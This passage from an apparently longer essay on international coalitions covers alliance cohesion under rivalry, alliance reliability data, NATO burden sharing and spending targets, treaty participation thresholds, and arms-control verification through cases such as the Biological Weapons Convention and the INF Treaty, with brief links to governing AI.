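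Once an Allied victory looked likely, Stalin and Churchill in particular manoeuvred for position in postwar Europe, according to The National Interest's *How Do Alliances End?*. In October 1944 they discussed how to divide influence in the Balkans. In May 1945, the month Germany surrendered, Churchill had his military planners study a war against the Soviet Union. The twenty-year alliance that Britain and the Soviet Union had signed in 1942 stayed formally in force until 1955, long after they had become adversaries.

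Distance is one likely reason this alliance outlasted the German threat by months while the Chinese one failed in the middle of a war. The Soviet and Western armies fought on opposite sides of Europe and had little to compete over until they approached each other, whereas the Chinese parties wanted to govern the same villages. Germany was also strong enough that each partner badly needed the others to keep fighting. But these are only two cases, and they differ in many other ways.

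### Can distrust make allies work harder?

Rivalry between partners may make their alliance more secure. Thucydides has envoys from Mytilene, an Athenian ally in revolt, tell the Spartans in 428 BC that only mutual fear makes an alliance secure. Niou and Zeigler built a model to see how this could be true.

Three players have resources that add up to 1, and each decides how much to spend on fighting. Two of them form an alliance against the third. A side's chance of winning is its share of the total spent, so if the allies together spend 0.2 and the outsider spends 0.3, the allies win 40% of the time. The winning side takes whatever the losing side did not spend, and allies divide the prize in proportion to their contributions. Because one ally's spending also protects the other's resources, each is tempted to spend too little.

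The model represents rivalry as a fixed probability, θ, that the alliance breaks up and all three players fight one another. A player that has spent little on forces is then vulnerable, because it needs those same forces to defend itself against its former partner. If each player starts with a third of the resources, the allies together spend (1 + *K*)²/9 and the outsider spends (1 + *K*)(2 − *K*)/9, where *K* is 1/3 + 2θ/3. The allies' share of the fighting power is (1 + *K*)/3. The table shows what these equations imply.

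| Chance that the alliance breaks up (θ) | Share of its resources each ally spends on fighting | Allies' share of all fighting power | Chance that they stay together and win | Payoff to each ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 44% | 44% | 0.123 |
| 25% | 38% | 50% | 38% | 0.125 |
| 50% | 46% | 56% | 28% | 0.123 |
| 100% | 67% | 67% | 0 | 0.111 |

In the first row, the allies trust each other completely. They have twice the outsider's resources but still lose more often than they win, because each free-rides on the other. As distrust grows, the allies spend more and become stronger. Niou and Zeigler call this the alliance paradox, and they also show that some rivalry can leave each ally better off than none.

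In this example, however, each ally's payoff rises by little more than 1% at best, while the chance that the alliance survives and wins falls with each row of the table. Niou and Zeigler acknowledge the trade-off between strength and stability. For someone whose coalition has to last, such a small gain doesn't seem worth the added risk.

Distrust can also change which ally spends the larger share of its resources on fighting. Suppose the stronger ally has 0.46 of the resources, the weaker has 0.29, and the outsider has 0.25. In the equations, with no rivalry between the allies, the weaker one spends about 1% of its resources on fighting and the stronger about 37%. If the alliance is as likely to break up as to hold, the weaker ally spends about 45% and the stronger about 35%. The weaker ally can no longer rely on the stronger one to do the fighting, because the two may soon have to fight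 each other.

All of this depends on the fact that in a military coalition, an army raised against the enemy also protects its owner from its partners. Restraint coalitions lack that feature. If a member of an arms limitation agreement fears its partners, it will want to keep some of the weapons it promised to give up, so distrust leads to cheating instead of more effort toward the shared goal.

### How often allies keep their word in war

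According to *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), two studies from the 1980s found that states honoured their alliances 27% and 23% of the time when war came. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) objected that many treaties cover only certain enemies or regions, and some don't promise fighting at all, so a state can stay out of an ally's war without breaking its promise.

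They therefore identified the alliances of the states in each war and checked whether each treaty applied to that war. They counted a commitment as honoured if the ally fought on its partner's side as promised, or stayed neutral if that was all it had promised. By this measure, states kept their commitments 74.5% of the time between 1816 and the end of the Second World War.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) extended the count to 2003, and the share of alliance commitments honoured fell to 50%. For defence pacts alone it was 41%. Storm reports 59 tests of defence pacts before 1945 and 43 from then on. She also gives a rate of 13.95%, which matches 6 honoured out of the 43 later cases. That would leave 36 honoured out of the earlier 59, or 61%.

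The fall from 61% to 14% is less alarming than it looks because the coding is strict. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as having joined a war only if it lost at least 100 soldiers in battle or sent at least 1,000 troops. By this standard, the United States broke all five of its promises that were tested after 1945. Two of these were to defend Honduras and El Salvador, which fought each other in 1969. Another was tested in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when American warships escorted supply convoys towards islands that China was shelling. The United States may have helped to end that crisis, but the case counts as a broken promise because American forces never entered the fighting.

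A more recent paper, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, estimates that states honored about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two hundred years. It also finds that alliances were less reliable after 1945, especially those with many members, but a handful of closely related cases account for much of the decline.

The larger problem is that attackers choose which alliances to test. Imagine 100 alliances, 80 reliable and 20 unreliable. Attackers can usually tell them apart, so they attack members of ten unreliable alliances and only two reliable ones. A researcher who studies those twelve wars will find that allies kept their word 17% of the time, although 80% of the alliances were reliable. Something like this may have happened after 1945. Storm calculates that war tested only 19% of the defence pacts active between 1945 and 2003, compared with 53% in the earlier period.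 Alliances that deterred an attack are missing from the count of promises kept and broken in war.

So we cannot use these rates to estimate how likely a given ally is to keep its promise, but they do show that a written promise and an attack on a partner are often not enough to make an ally help. The attack may threaten the partner's survival without threatening the ally's. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* similarly reports that reliability depends on the strategic situation and the opportunities to back out, not on shared democratic values.

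### NATO without the Soviet Union

NATO is the hardest alliance to explain for the view that threats hold alliances together. Soon after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, commentators predicted that NATO would dissolve too. Walt, who had been one of the pessimists, conceded by 1997 that the alliance had proved tougher than many had expected, but he still thought it would dissolve eventually.

He gives several reasons for NATO's survival. The United States was able and willing to carry much of the cost. The alliance had a large staff and a wider circle of officers, officials and analysts who had built their careers on it. It also had bases, plans and procedures that were cheaper to keep than they had been to create, and its members used them in the Gulf War of 1991 and in Bosnia in 1995.

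In *Alliances as Institutions*, Rafferty (2000) emphasises how the alliance is organised. Regular consultation gives members better information and lets them pursue their interests from inside, so they would lose more by leaving. Over time they may also grow attached to the alliance's norms. In her model, an alliance that performs well persists, and it takes on new tasks if its members are strongly attached to its norms. One that performs badly dissolves, unless its members are attached enough to save a smaller version of it.

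The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance opposing NATO, also had an organisation, but its members dissolved it as soon as they could. The National Interest describes it as a coercive alliance that its members were desperate to escape. Committees and headquarters evidently do little for an alliance whose members never wanted to be in it. Explaining survival by loyalty also risks being circular, because the main evidence that members are loyal is often that they have stayed.

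NATO's history supports only the modest conclusion that an organisation can carry an alliance through years of low danger if its members built it while they were afraid, as NATO's members did during forty years of Soviet threat. A defender of the threat account could reply that the danger never quite went away. On this view, NATO was a hedge against an uncertain future, and the central European countries that joined from 1999 were plainly thinking about Russia. Finland and Sweden applied within months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, as the threat account would predict. That is fair, but if any worry about the future counts as a threat, no alliance's survival could count against the account.

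An alliance can also decay without showing it during those quiet years. Walt compares an ageing alliance to Dorian Gray, the Oscar Wilde character who stays young while his portrait ages. Members keep meeting and issuing communiqués on schedule, and as long as nobody asks them to do anything difficult, they may not notice how far their interests have diverged.

### Signs that a threat is losing its hold

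Members' statements about one another are poor evidence of whether the threat alone will hold them together. During the Second World War, American leaders presented Stalin as "Uncle Joe", and Soviet and East European officials praised the fraternity of the Warsaw Pact for as long as it existed. Members' behavior when cooperation requires them to give something up is better evidence.

An early sign that the threat alone won't hold members together is that they begin to disagree about how large it is. Naxos tried to leave the Delian League while Athens was still fighting Persia, presumably because it no longer thought the protection was worth what it contributed. These disagreements show up in budgets and deployments before anyone announces them. A member that still calls the enemy a mortal danger but has begun to bring its troops home probably thinks the danger has shrunk.

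A member may also move out of danger while the others remain in it. Sparta did so once the Persians had left mainland Greece. France did something similar in the 1960s when Charles de Gaulle took it out of NATO's integrated military command. Walt notes that France could do this because the American commitment to the rest of Europe protected it anyway. A new weapon or a friendly assurance from the enemy can also make a member feel safer, so a coalition's builder has to keep reassessing how exposed each member is.

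Planning for the rivalry that will follow victory is harder to interpret. Every competent government does some of it, and the Allies still finished the war with Japan after Churchill ordered a study of war with the Soviet Union. Such planning becomes serious when a member weakens its position against the enemy to strengthen its position against a partner, as the Nationalists did in Anhui when they attacked Communist troops who were supposed to be fighting Japan.

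## Choosing members and dividing the costs

Whoever builds a coalition has to decide which parties must be in it and how to divide the costs. These decisions affect each other because a party whose absence would ruin the effort can set terms for joining. A country that feels safer than its partners will want to contribute less, and it may not want to join at all.

### A few indispensable members or many

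A party is indispensable to a coalition if the others could not contain the danger without it, even if they all kept their promises. By this test, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, needed only five members, because the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy owned nearly all the world's modern battleships.

A small group can usually agree on deeper commitments than a large one. Suppose ten countries each emit 100 units of a pollutant. Five would accept a cut of 40%, and the other five would accept no more than 10%. A treaty that needs everyone's consent and sets the same cut for all can require only 10%, which removes 100 units. A treaty among only the five countries willing to cut 40% would remove 200.

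The smaller treaty can lose this advantage through what economists call leakage, where outsiders respond by polluting more, for instance because factories move to them. If this extra pollution offsets half of the five members' cuts, the small treaty removes only 100 units, the same as the broad one. With any more leakage, the broad treaty does better. Embargoes have the same weakness. When the United States cut grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980 over its invasion of Afghanistan, Argentina refused to take part and sold the Soviet Union much of the grain it needed.

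Small groups also have trouble getting outsiders to accept their rules. The United States and the Soviet Union largely drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars every other member from having them. India has always refused to sign, calling the treaty discriminatory. These refusals matter most when the coalition needs something from outsiders, such as access for inspectors.

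Defensive alliances can be broad because a new ally seldom takes protection away from the existing ones, as the economists Olson and Zeckhauser point out in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They thought that once NATO was defending West Germany and France, defending Belgium too cost almost nothing extra. A coalition to restrain AI, by contrast, has to inspect each new member, and each may demand weaker terms.

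One compromise is to start with a small group and admit others later on the terms already set. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, began with 24 signatories in 1987 and now includes every member of the United Nations.

### Minimum-participation clauses

Early joiners risk restraining themselves while their competitors carry on. A minimum-participation clause removes this risk by delaying everyone's obligations until enough parties have joined. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covered. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 countries, including enough industrialized ones to cover 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions.

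Such a clause can also discourage free-riding. In the earlier example of ten identical parties, each would do better to join if the treaty took effect only when all ten had joined. But if one refused, the other nine would still gain by going ahead without it, so they would have a good reason to rewrite the clause. The tenth may wait for them to do so. The clause is most convincing when it requires no more members than the others need.

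A high threshold for a treaty to take effect also gives the last parties to join a great deal of bargaining power. After the United States abandoned Kyoto in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which had produced about 17% of the emissions counted toward the threshold. Russia obtained a more generous allowance for the carbon its forests absorb. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. Kyoto took effect in February 2005.

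The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, so any one of them can block it. Thirty years later, it has still not taken effect. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed only 50 ratifications, from any countries, and took effect in 2021 without a single nuclear-armed member. Countries with nothing to give up can easily meet a threshold based on the number of ratifications, so it's usually better to require ratification by countries that together account for a set share of the dangerous activity.

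These clauses normally protect members only when a treaty first takes effect. Kyoto stayed in force for the others when Canada withdrew. But under the Washington Naval Treaty, one power's notice of withdrawal ended the treaty for all five.

### Why the larger ally pays more

Olson and Zeckhauser asked why the United States spent a larger share of its income on defence than most of its NATO allies, even though many of them were closer to the Soviet Union. They imagined two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which pay the same price for defence. Big Atlantis values any given amount of protection more.

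Suppose a brigade costs 5 and Big, which is twice the size of Little, values protection twice as much. The first five brigades are worth 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4 to Big, and 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 to Little. A sixth is worth nothing to either.

On its own, Big buys four brigades, because a fifth would be worth less than it costs, and Little buys three. If they form an alliance in which every brigade protects both countries, they have seven between them. That is more than either wants to pay for, so both start cutting brigades.

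Big wants four brigades in total, whoever owns them, while Little wants only three. When there are four, Little can disband one of its own, which saves it 5 and loses it only 4 in protection. Big then replaces that brigade, because the fourth brigade is worth 8 to Big. This continues until Big has four brigades and Little has none.

| Arrangement | Brigades | Big pays | Little pays | Big's net gain | Little's net gain |
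|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 4 and 3, separately | 20 | 15 | 36 | 9 |
| Alliance, each decides for itself | 4 | 20 | 0 | 36 | 28 |
| Alliance, costs split equally | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 47.5 | 17.5 |
| Alliance, costs split two to one | 5 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 43.3 | 21.7 |

When each country decides for itself, Big pays the whole cost but gets only two-thirds of the benefit, and is no better off than it was alone. The alliance also has too few brigades, because a fifth brigade would be worth 6 to the two countries together but neither will pay 5 for it.

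Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy is for members to split the cost of each extra unit in proportion to what each gains from it. If the fifth brigade costs 5 and is worth 4 to Big and 2 to Little, Big pays 3.3 and Little pays 1.7, so both want it.

Little would still rather have Big pay for everything. Big could press Little to share the cost by threatening to leave it out, since Little gets only 9 on its own. But Olson and Zeckhauser observe that the larger powers lose this threat once they sign the alliance treaty. Such treaties usually leave the division of costs for later, so coalition builders should settle the shares before they promise protection.

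The burden is less lopsided in practice than in the example. Protection from an ally is like extra income, and a country will normally spend some of it on more defence. In an all-out war, the country may spend all of it on defence. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States added more and more strength to their side.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on 14 NATO members in 1964. They ranked the countries by national income and by the share of it they spent on defence, and found a statistically significant correlation of 0.49 between the two rankings, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the result depends heavily on the United States, which came first in both rankings. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.36, which could easily be chance with only 13 countries.

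### Private benefits

Portugal fits the theory worst. It had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but spent 7.7% of its income on defence, second only to the United States. It was fighting to keep its colony in Angola, a war that had nothing to do with NATO. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.73.

Economists now describe such spending with the joint-product model, in which the same forces provide both shared protection and a private benefit to their owner. Suppose Little needs one brigade to guard a colony, and guarding it is worth an extra 4 to Little alone. Little will keep that brigade even if Big has four. Big then cuts back to three, and Little pays a quarter of the total cost instead of nothing.

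Olson and Zeckhauser had already recognised this possibility. They also noted that allies who distrust one another may keep larger forces, an idea Niou and Zeigler later developed. The lesson for restraint coalitions is to look for restraint that also benefits the member privately. Closing a coal plant, for example, cleans the air in the nearby city as well as helping the climate.

A broader test raises more doubts about the theory. Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. He measured each member's economic weight by its share of the allies' combined GDP, then compared how military spending changed among members with different weights. He found little evidence for the theory's prediction that members with small shares would let their spending slip.

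Statecraft Lab (2021), where Alley was a research associate, suggests that alliance security may be less of a public good than the theory assumes, or that members may bargain over their contributions. Both seem plausible, because an ally can decide not to rescue a partner that has done nothing for itself. But Alley looked at changes in spending, while Olson and Zeckhauser compared levels in a single year, so his finding and theirs could both be correct. His result is a good reason not to assume that small members will free-ride, though it doesn't show that they never do.

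### NATO's spending targets

NATO has tried to even out the burden by asking each ally to spend a set share of its GDP on defence. Its defence ministers agreed on 2% in 2006, and NATO leaders adopted the figure in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. At The Hague in 2025, they raised the target to 5% by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for related spending, such as protecting infrastructure. Allies must submit annual plans and will review the arrangement in 2029.

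According to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), only three of 27 allies met NATO's target of spending 2% of GDP on defense in 2014, and only seven of 29 did in 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. European allies and Canada then raised their spending by 54% in real terms in three years.

In its annual report for 2025, NATO announced that all allies had reported spending at least 2% of GDP on defence. *Defence Spending* (2026), by the Estonian research institute ICDS, however, gives revised figures that NATO published in July, which put Czechia, Slovenia and Albania below 2% in 2025. The latest estimates for 2026 put only Slovenia below the old target, at 1.61%.

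Five NATO allies should spend more than 3.5% of GDP on defence this year. Lithuania leads with 5.33%, ahead of Estonia at 5.11% and Latvia at 4.92%, while Poland should reach 4.68% and Greece 3.65%. All five spend a larger share than the United States, which RMF24's *Polska w czołówce, USA poniżej progu* (2026) lists at 3.17%, with Germany at 2.69% and France at 2.22%. The top four all border Russia, while Greece also arms itself against Turkey, another NATO member. Exposure to danger and private benefits explain this ranking better than a country's size does.

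The United States still spends more than all the other allies combined. ICDS puts the European and Canadian share of NATO's total spending at 42.7% in 2026, up from 30.3% in 2021. The agreement has no fixed penalty for missing the target, and the big increases came after the 2022 invasion, so the target itself probably explains only part of the rise. American pressure also grew over these years, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the war.

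NATO has a small common budget with fixed shares. It came to about €4.6 billion in 2025, and a formula based on national income sets the American share at about 14.9%, as CSIS reports. But the budget is well under 1% of what the allies spend on defence, and each government decides the rest of its spending for itself.

### Paying for the Gulf War

Foreign governments pledged roughly $54 billion to the United States toward the cost of the 1991 Gulf War. Saudi Arabia promised $16.8 billion, Kuwait $16.1 billion and the United Arab Emirates $4.1 billion, together more than two-thirds of the total. These three states were rich, and they had the most to lose if Iraq kept Kuwait. Japan promised $10 billion and Germany $6.6 billion, partly because both faced constitutional and political obstacles to sending troops.

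Foreign contributions covered almost nine-tenths of what the Gulf War cost the United States. The United States, for its part, cancelled about $7 billion of Egypt's military debt. This was a side payment to a poor country whose participation made the coalition more acceptable in the Arab world.

This success would be hard to repeat in a long-lasting coalition. The war was short, and the donors could see what they were paying for. The United States could also put strong pressure on them. In September 1990 the House of Representatives voted to start withdrawing American troops from Japan unless Japan paid more of the cost of keeping them there.

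### The Multilateral Fund

China and India stayed out of the original Montreal Protocol. They had contributed little to the damage to the ozone layer, and they expected to need the banned chemicals for refrigerators as their people grew richer. Their refusal threatened the treaty, because their growing production could have cancelled out the cuts elsewhere.

In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Richer members contribute on a scale based on the one the United Nations uses for its own budget. A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries decides how to spend the money, and neither group can outvote the other.

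The fund pays only the incremental cost, meaning what a country spends beyond what it would have spent anyway. If a factory needs new equipment that would normally cost $10 million, and a version that doesn't use the banned chemicals costs $14 million, the fund can pay the extra $4 million. A country could be tempted to build factories that use the banned chemicals to collect money for converting them, so the fund doesn't pay to convert plants that started using the original chemicals after July 1995.

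For 2024 to 2026 the members agreed on a budget of $965 million, less than 2% of the Gulf War pledges. The fund could be small because substitutes for the chemicals turned out to be fairly cheap. The members also restricted trade with non-members, so the money alone probably didn't bring China and India in.

### The patron's dilemma

A large member that pays too much can threaten to leave, but the other members may have reason to doubt the threat. In the Atlantis example, if Little believed Big would leave, it would buy three brigades for itself. If these also protected Big, Big would get protection worth 48 for free. But Little knows that if it bought no brigades, Big would rather pay for four than have none. Olson and Zeckhauser doubted for the same reason that the United States could make its allies pay by threatening to disarm.

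A threat to withdraw from a particular ally is easier to believe. *Achieving burden-sharing* (Blankenship, 2025) argues that such a threat works best if the ally would suffer badly without the protector's help and thinks the protector might leave. The ally must also trust the protector to stay if the ally complies. In the early 1970s, President Nixon told NATO allies that higher defence spending would help him resist calls in Congress to bring troops home, and West Germany in particular spent more.

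If the protector plans to leave anyway, its allies have a reason to delay building up their forces, because doing so would make the withdrawal easier. But they may not be willing to risk being unprepared if it leaves. South Korea substantially increased its defence spending after Jimmy Carter promised to withdraw American ground troops, though opposition in Congress and his own administration eventually stopped him.

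An ally able to defend itself has less need to do what its protector wants. In *Managing the Dilemmas of Alliance Burden Sharing*, Blankenship (2024) warns that pressure to share the burden may lead allies to find other partners, become neutral or build nuclear weapons. South Korea started a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, but Washington stopped it with threats, assurances and pressure on suppliers. France, which had strong forces of its own and lay far from the front line, left NATO's military command and exchanged large dollar reserves for gold.

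Blankenship advises the United States to press for larger contributions mainly from allies that are exposed to danger and only moderate in size. Poland, for example, can contribute a lot but has good reason to stay close to the United States. Large Western European countries are harder to frighten and better able to act independently. Integrating allied forces reduces the risk that allies will act alone, because armies that depend on one another find it harder to fight separately.

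The record of past threats may make threats look more effective than they are. According to the publisher's summary of *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma* (Blankenship 2023), the United States has in some cases not pressed its allies at all. If presidents made threats mainly where they expected them to work, the same threats would be less effective elsewhere.

The Trump administration is now testing the idea. In August 2026 the Pentagon said that cuts to its roughly 80,000 troops in Europe would depend on how far allies took over their own conventional defence (Cook, *US defense review presses NATO allies*, 2026). By November, unnamed officials expected a cut of about 5,000 instead of the 25,000 that some allies had feared (The Straits Times, *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal*, 2026). The officials credited higher allied spending, but also said the Pentagon had realised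 how much it needed its European bases for the war with Iran.

If they are right, the United States gets a large private benefit from staying, which makes its threat to leave less believable. The outcome is still open, and diplomats quoted in UNN's *The US may postpone a major decision on its military presence* (2026) do not expect Washington to announce its decision until 2027.

### Four ways to divide the burden

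Splitting costs equally suits members that are similar. When members are unequal, it causes disputes about how much to do as well as who should pay. If Big and Little split the cost of every brigade equally, each pays 2.5 for the fifth one, which is worth 4 to Big but only 2 to Little, so Big will want five brigades and Little will want four.

In a restraint coalition, even the meaning of "equal" may be unclear. Suppose one country has 100 missiles and another has 20. If each gives up half, the first still has five times as many, but if both accept a limit of 20, the first gives up 80 and the second gives up nothing. Under a naval treaty, Japan accepted a limit of three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each keep. The ratio caused lasting resentment in Japan, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

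Shares based on capacity to pay, such as NATO's percentages of GDP, are simple to calculate and larger for richer members. They fail when a rich member feels safe enough to refuse its share. Spain, which is far from Russia, obtained an exemption from the 5% target. A member can also meet its target without adding much to the common defence, because NATO counts military pensions as defence spending.

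Dividing costs in proportion to benefit gives members the best reason to support the right amount of protection, and the Gulf War payments came fairly close to this. But each member has a reason to understate how much it values protection, because nobody else knows the exact value. The rule also fails when the countries in most danger are too poor to pay.

Side payments can bring in a member that would lose by joining, provided the others gain more than it loses. In the ten-party example, each party that joins after the first four loses 2.5 but gives the other nine a total of 9, so they can compensate it and still gain. However, each donor would prefer the others to pay, and members that would have joined anyway may demand payment too. Money also can't easily compensate a country for giving up a weapon that it believes its survival depends on. Payment in the form of advanced technology may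 even help the recipient break out of the agreement later.

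## Checking that members comply

A member that gives up something profitable wants to know whether its partners have done the same. Verification has to catch any violation large enough to matter, and soon enough for the other members to respond, which meant within six months in the earlier two-country example. It also can't expose so many secrets that members refuse to let inspectors in.

Some ways of checking compliance need no help from the state being checked. Harack, Trager and colleagues call these methods unilateral in *Verification for International AI Governance*, which examines how states could check AI agreements, mainly by monitoring chips and data centres. Their examples are satellite imagery and intelligence operations. Cooperative methods, such as inspections, work only if the state being checked takes part.

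### Transparency and security

Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals don't agree to arm less and save the money. The usual answer, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, can't be the whole explanation, because a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they liked.

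Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors also see things that have nothing to do with the agreement. Inspectors who visit a base to check that it holds no banned missiles may learn how to attack it. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

In a simplified version of their model, a state that secretly tries to build a weapon succeeds in any month with probability λ. If it hasn't succeeded, monitors detect the attempt with probability τ. The attempt costs *k* a month. Success is worth *G* more to the state than being caught, and *S* is the reward for complying, which it loses if it succeeds or is caught. Leaving out discounting, complying is at least as good as cheating if

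[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Let *k* be 1, *S* be 10 and *G* be 50. If λ is 10%, the right side is 4, and τ must be at least 33%. If λ is 20%, the right side is 9, and τ must be at least 87.5%. Suppose that any monitoring with τ above 60% would reveal enough to make an attack attractive. Then the two states can agree on any level between 33% and 60% if λ is 10%, but no level satisfies both if λ is 20%.

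Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use beyond whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state whose rival broke the deal would be no worse off than if there had been no deal and the rival had armed anyway. They report similar results when both states can arm. But this is less reassuring for a disarmament treaty than for a promise not to build something new, because a member that has scrapped its own weapons would start its response from further behind.

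### When rivals can still agree

Rivals can do without inspectors if the forbidden thing is hard to hide and slow to build. The powers that signed the Washington Naval Treaty could rely on spies and newspapers because battleships took years to build and were built in the open. The same powers failed to limit armies and aircraft. Factories that made civilian planes could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked a limit on aircraft, as Allied inspectors had done in Germany after the First World War. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have seen how far its military stocks had run down.

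Inspections are easier to accept if the sites hold few other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the nuclear material for bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production takes place at a small number of large plants, which civilian firms may own. Turning the material into weapons is quick and could happen at many military bases, so inspectors would need access to all of them.

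A neutral inspectorate could in principle report whether a state was complying and keep everything else secret. This failed in Iraq after the 1991 war, when the CIA penetrated the UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting against Saddam Hussein. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at sites like these. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996.

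Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings support this account, since his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. That claim is less certain, because Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to resist full inspections.

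Their third setting is the Cold War. They calculate that arms races in the three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. So the problem arose in some of the most expensive rivalries in history, but they don't claim that solving it would have saved all that money.

### What random inspections find

Suppose members have declared 100 sites, one of which hides a violation. Inspectors visit ten sites at random each quarter and always recognise the violation if they visit its site. They have a 90% chance of missing it each quarter, so their chance of missing it for a whole year is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. They need 22 rounds, or five and a half years, to have a 90% chance of finding it.

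The table compares this with visiting 30 sites a quarter, and with intelligence that correctly narrows the search to 20 sites.

| Visits each quarter | Chance of finding it within six months | Chance of missing it for a year | Rounds for a 90% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 sites | 19% | 66% | 22 |
| 30 of 100 sites | 51% | 24% | 7 |
| 10 of 20 suspect sites | 75% | 6% | 4 |

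Good intelligence improves the chance of detection more than tripling the number of visits does, and it exposes fewer sites to foreign inspectors. But if the shortlist has a one-in-five chance of omitting the site in violation, the chance of missing the violation for a year rises to 25%, about the same as with 30 random visits. Inspectors who visit only shortlisted sites can never have more than an 80% chance of finding the violation, so some visits should stay random.

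Inspectors could instead visit ten new sites each quarter and cover all 100 in two and a half years. This works if the cheat can't move the violation. Otherwise, the cheat will move it to a site the inspectors have just left.

Larger violations are also easier to detect. If the cheat needs five of the 100 sites, ten random visits a quarter have only about a 12% chance of missing all of them for a year. If there is one guilty site and inspectors recognise the violation only half the time, the chance of missing it rises to 81%. Biological weapons are hard to verify because a programme can be small and much of its equipment also has innocent uses, which makes a violation hard to recognise.

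### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and production of these weapons but did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within two years of signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories, as cover for an expanded weapons programme. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

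In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature.

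Inspections might not have stopped the programme. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq hid most of its own biological weapons programme from UN inspectors for years after the 1991 war, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. A scheme to protect defectors and other informants may therefore help as much as more inspectors. Members of the convention negotiated an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and could expose the secrets of drug companies and of US defensive research.

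### The INF Treaty

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Many of these missiles were on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily lose track of. The United States at first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories.

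The negotiators settled for a more limited arrangement, in which each side could keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at one plant on the other's territory, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans monitored a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, and the Soviets monitored a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a plant was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The agreement also allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at listed sites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that this quota later fell to 15 and then to ten.

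The system worked well for what it covered. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles and carried out 1,391 inspections, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001). The inspections ended on schedule in May 2001, but the ban had no end date.

American intelligence believes that Russia began developing a banned missile, the 9M729, a few years later. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation* (2018), Coats explained how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed flights of more than 500 km from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but together they helped Russia develop a missile that could fly a banned distance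 from a mobile launcher.

The inspections might have missed this even if they had continued. They covered only the sites named in the treaty, and a different organisation, the Novator design bureau, developed the missile.

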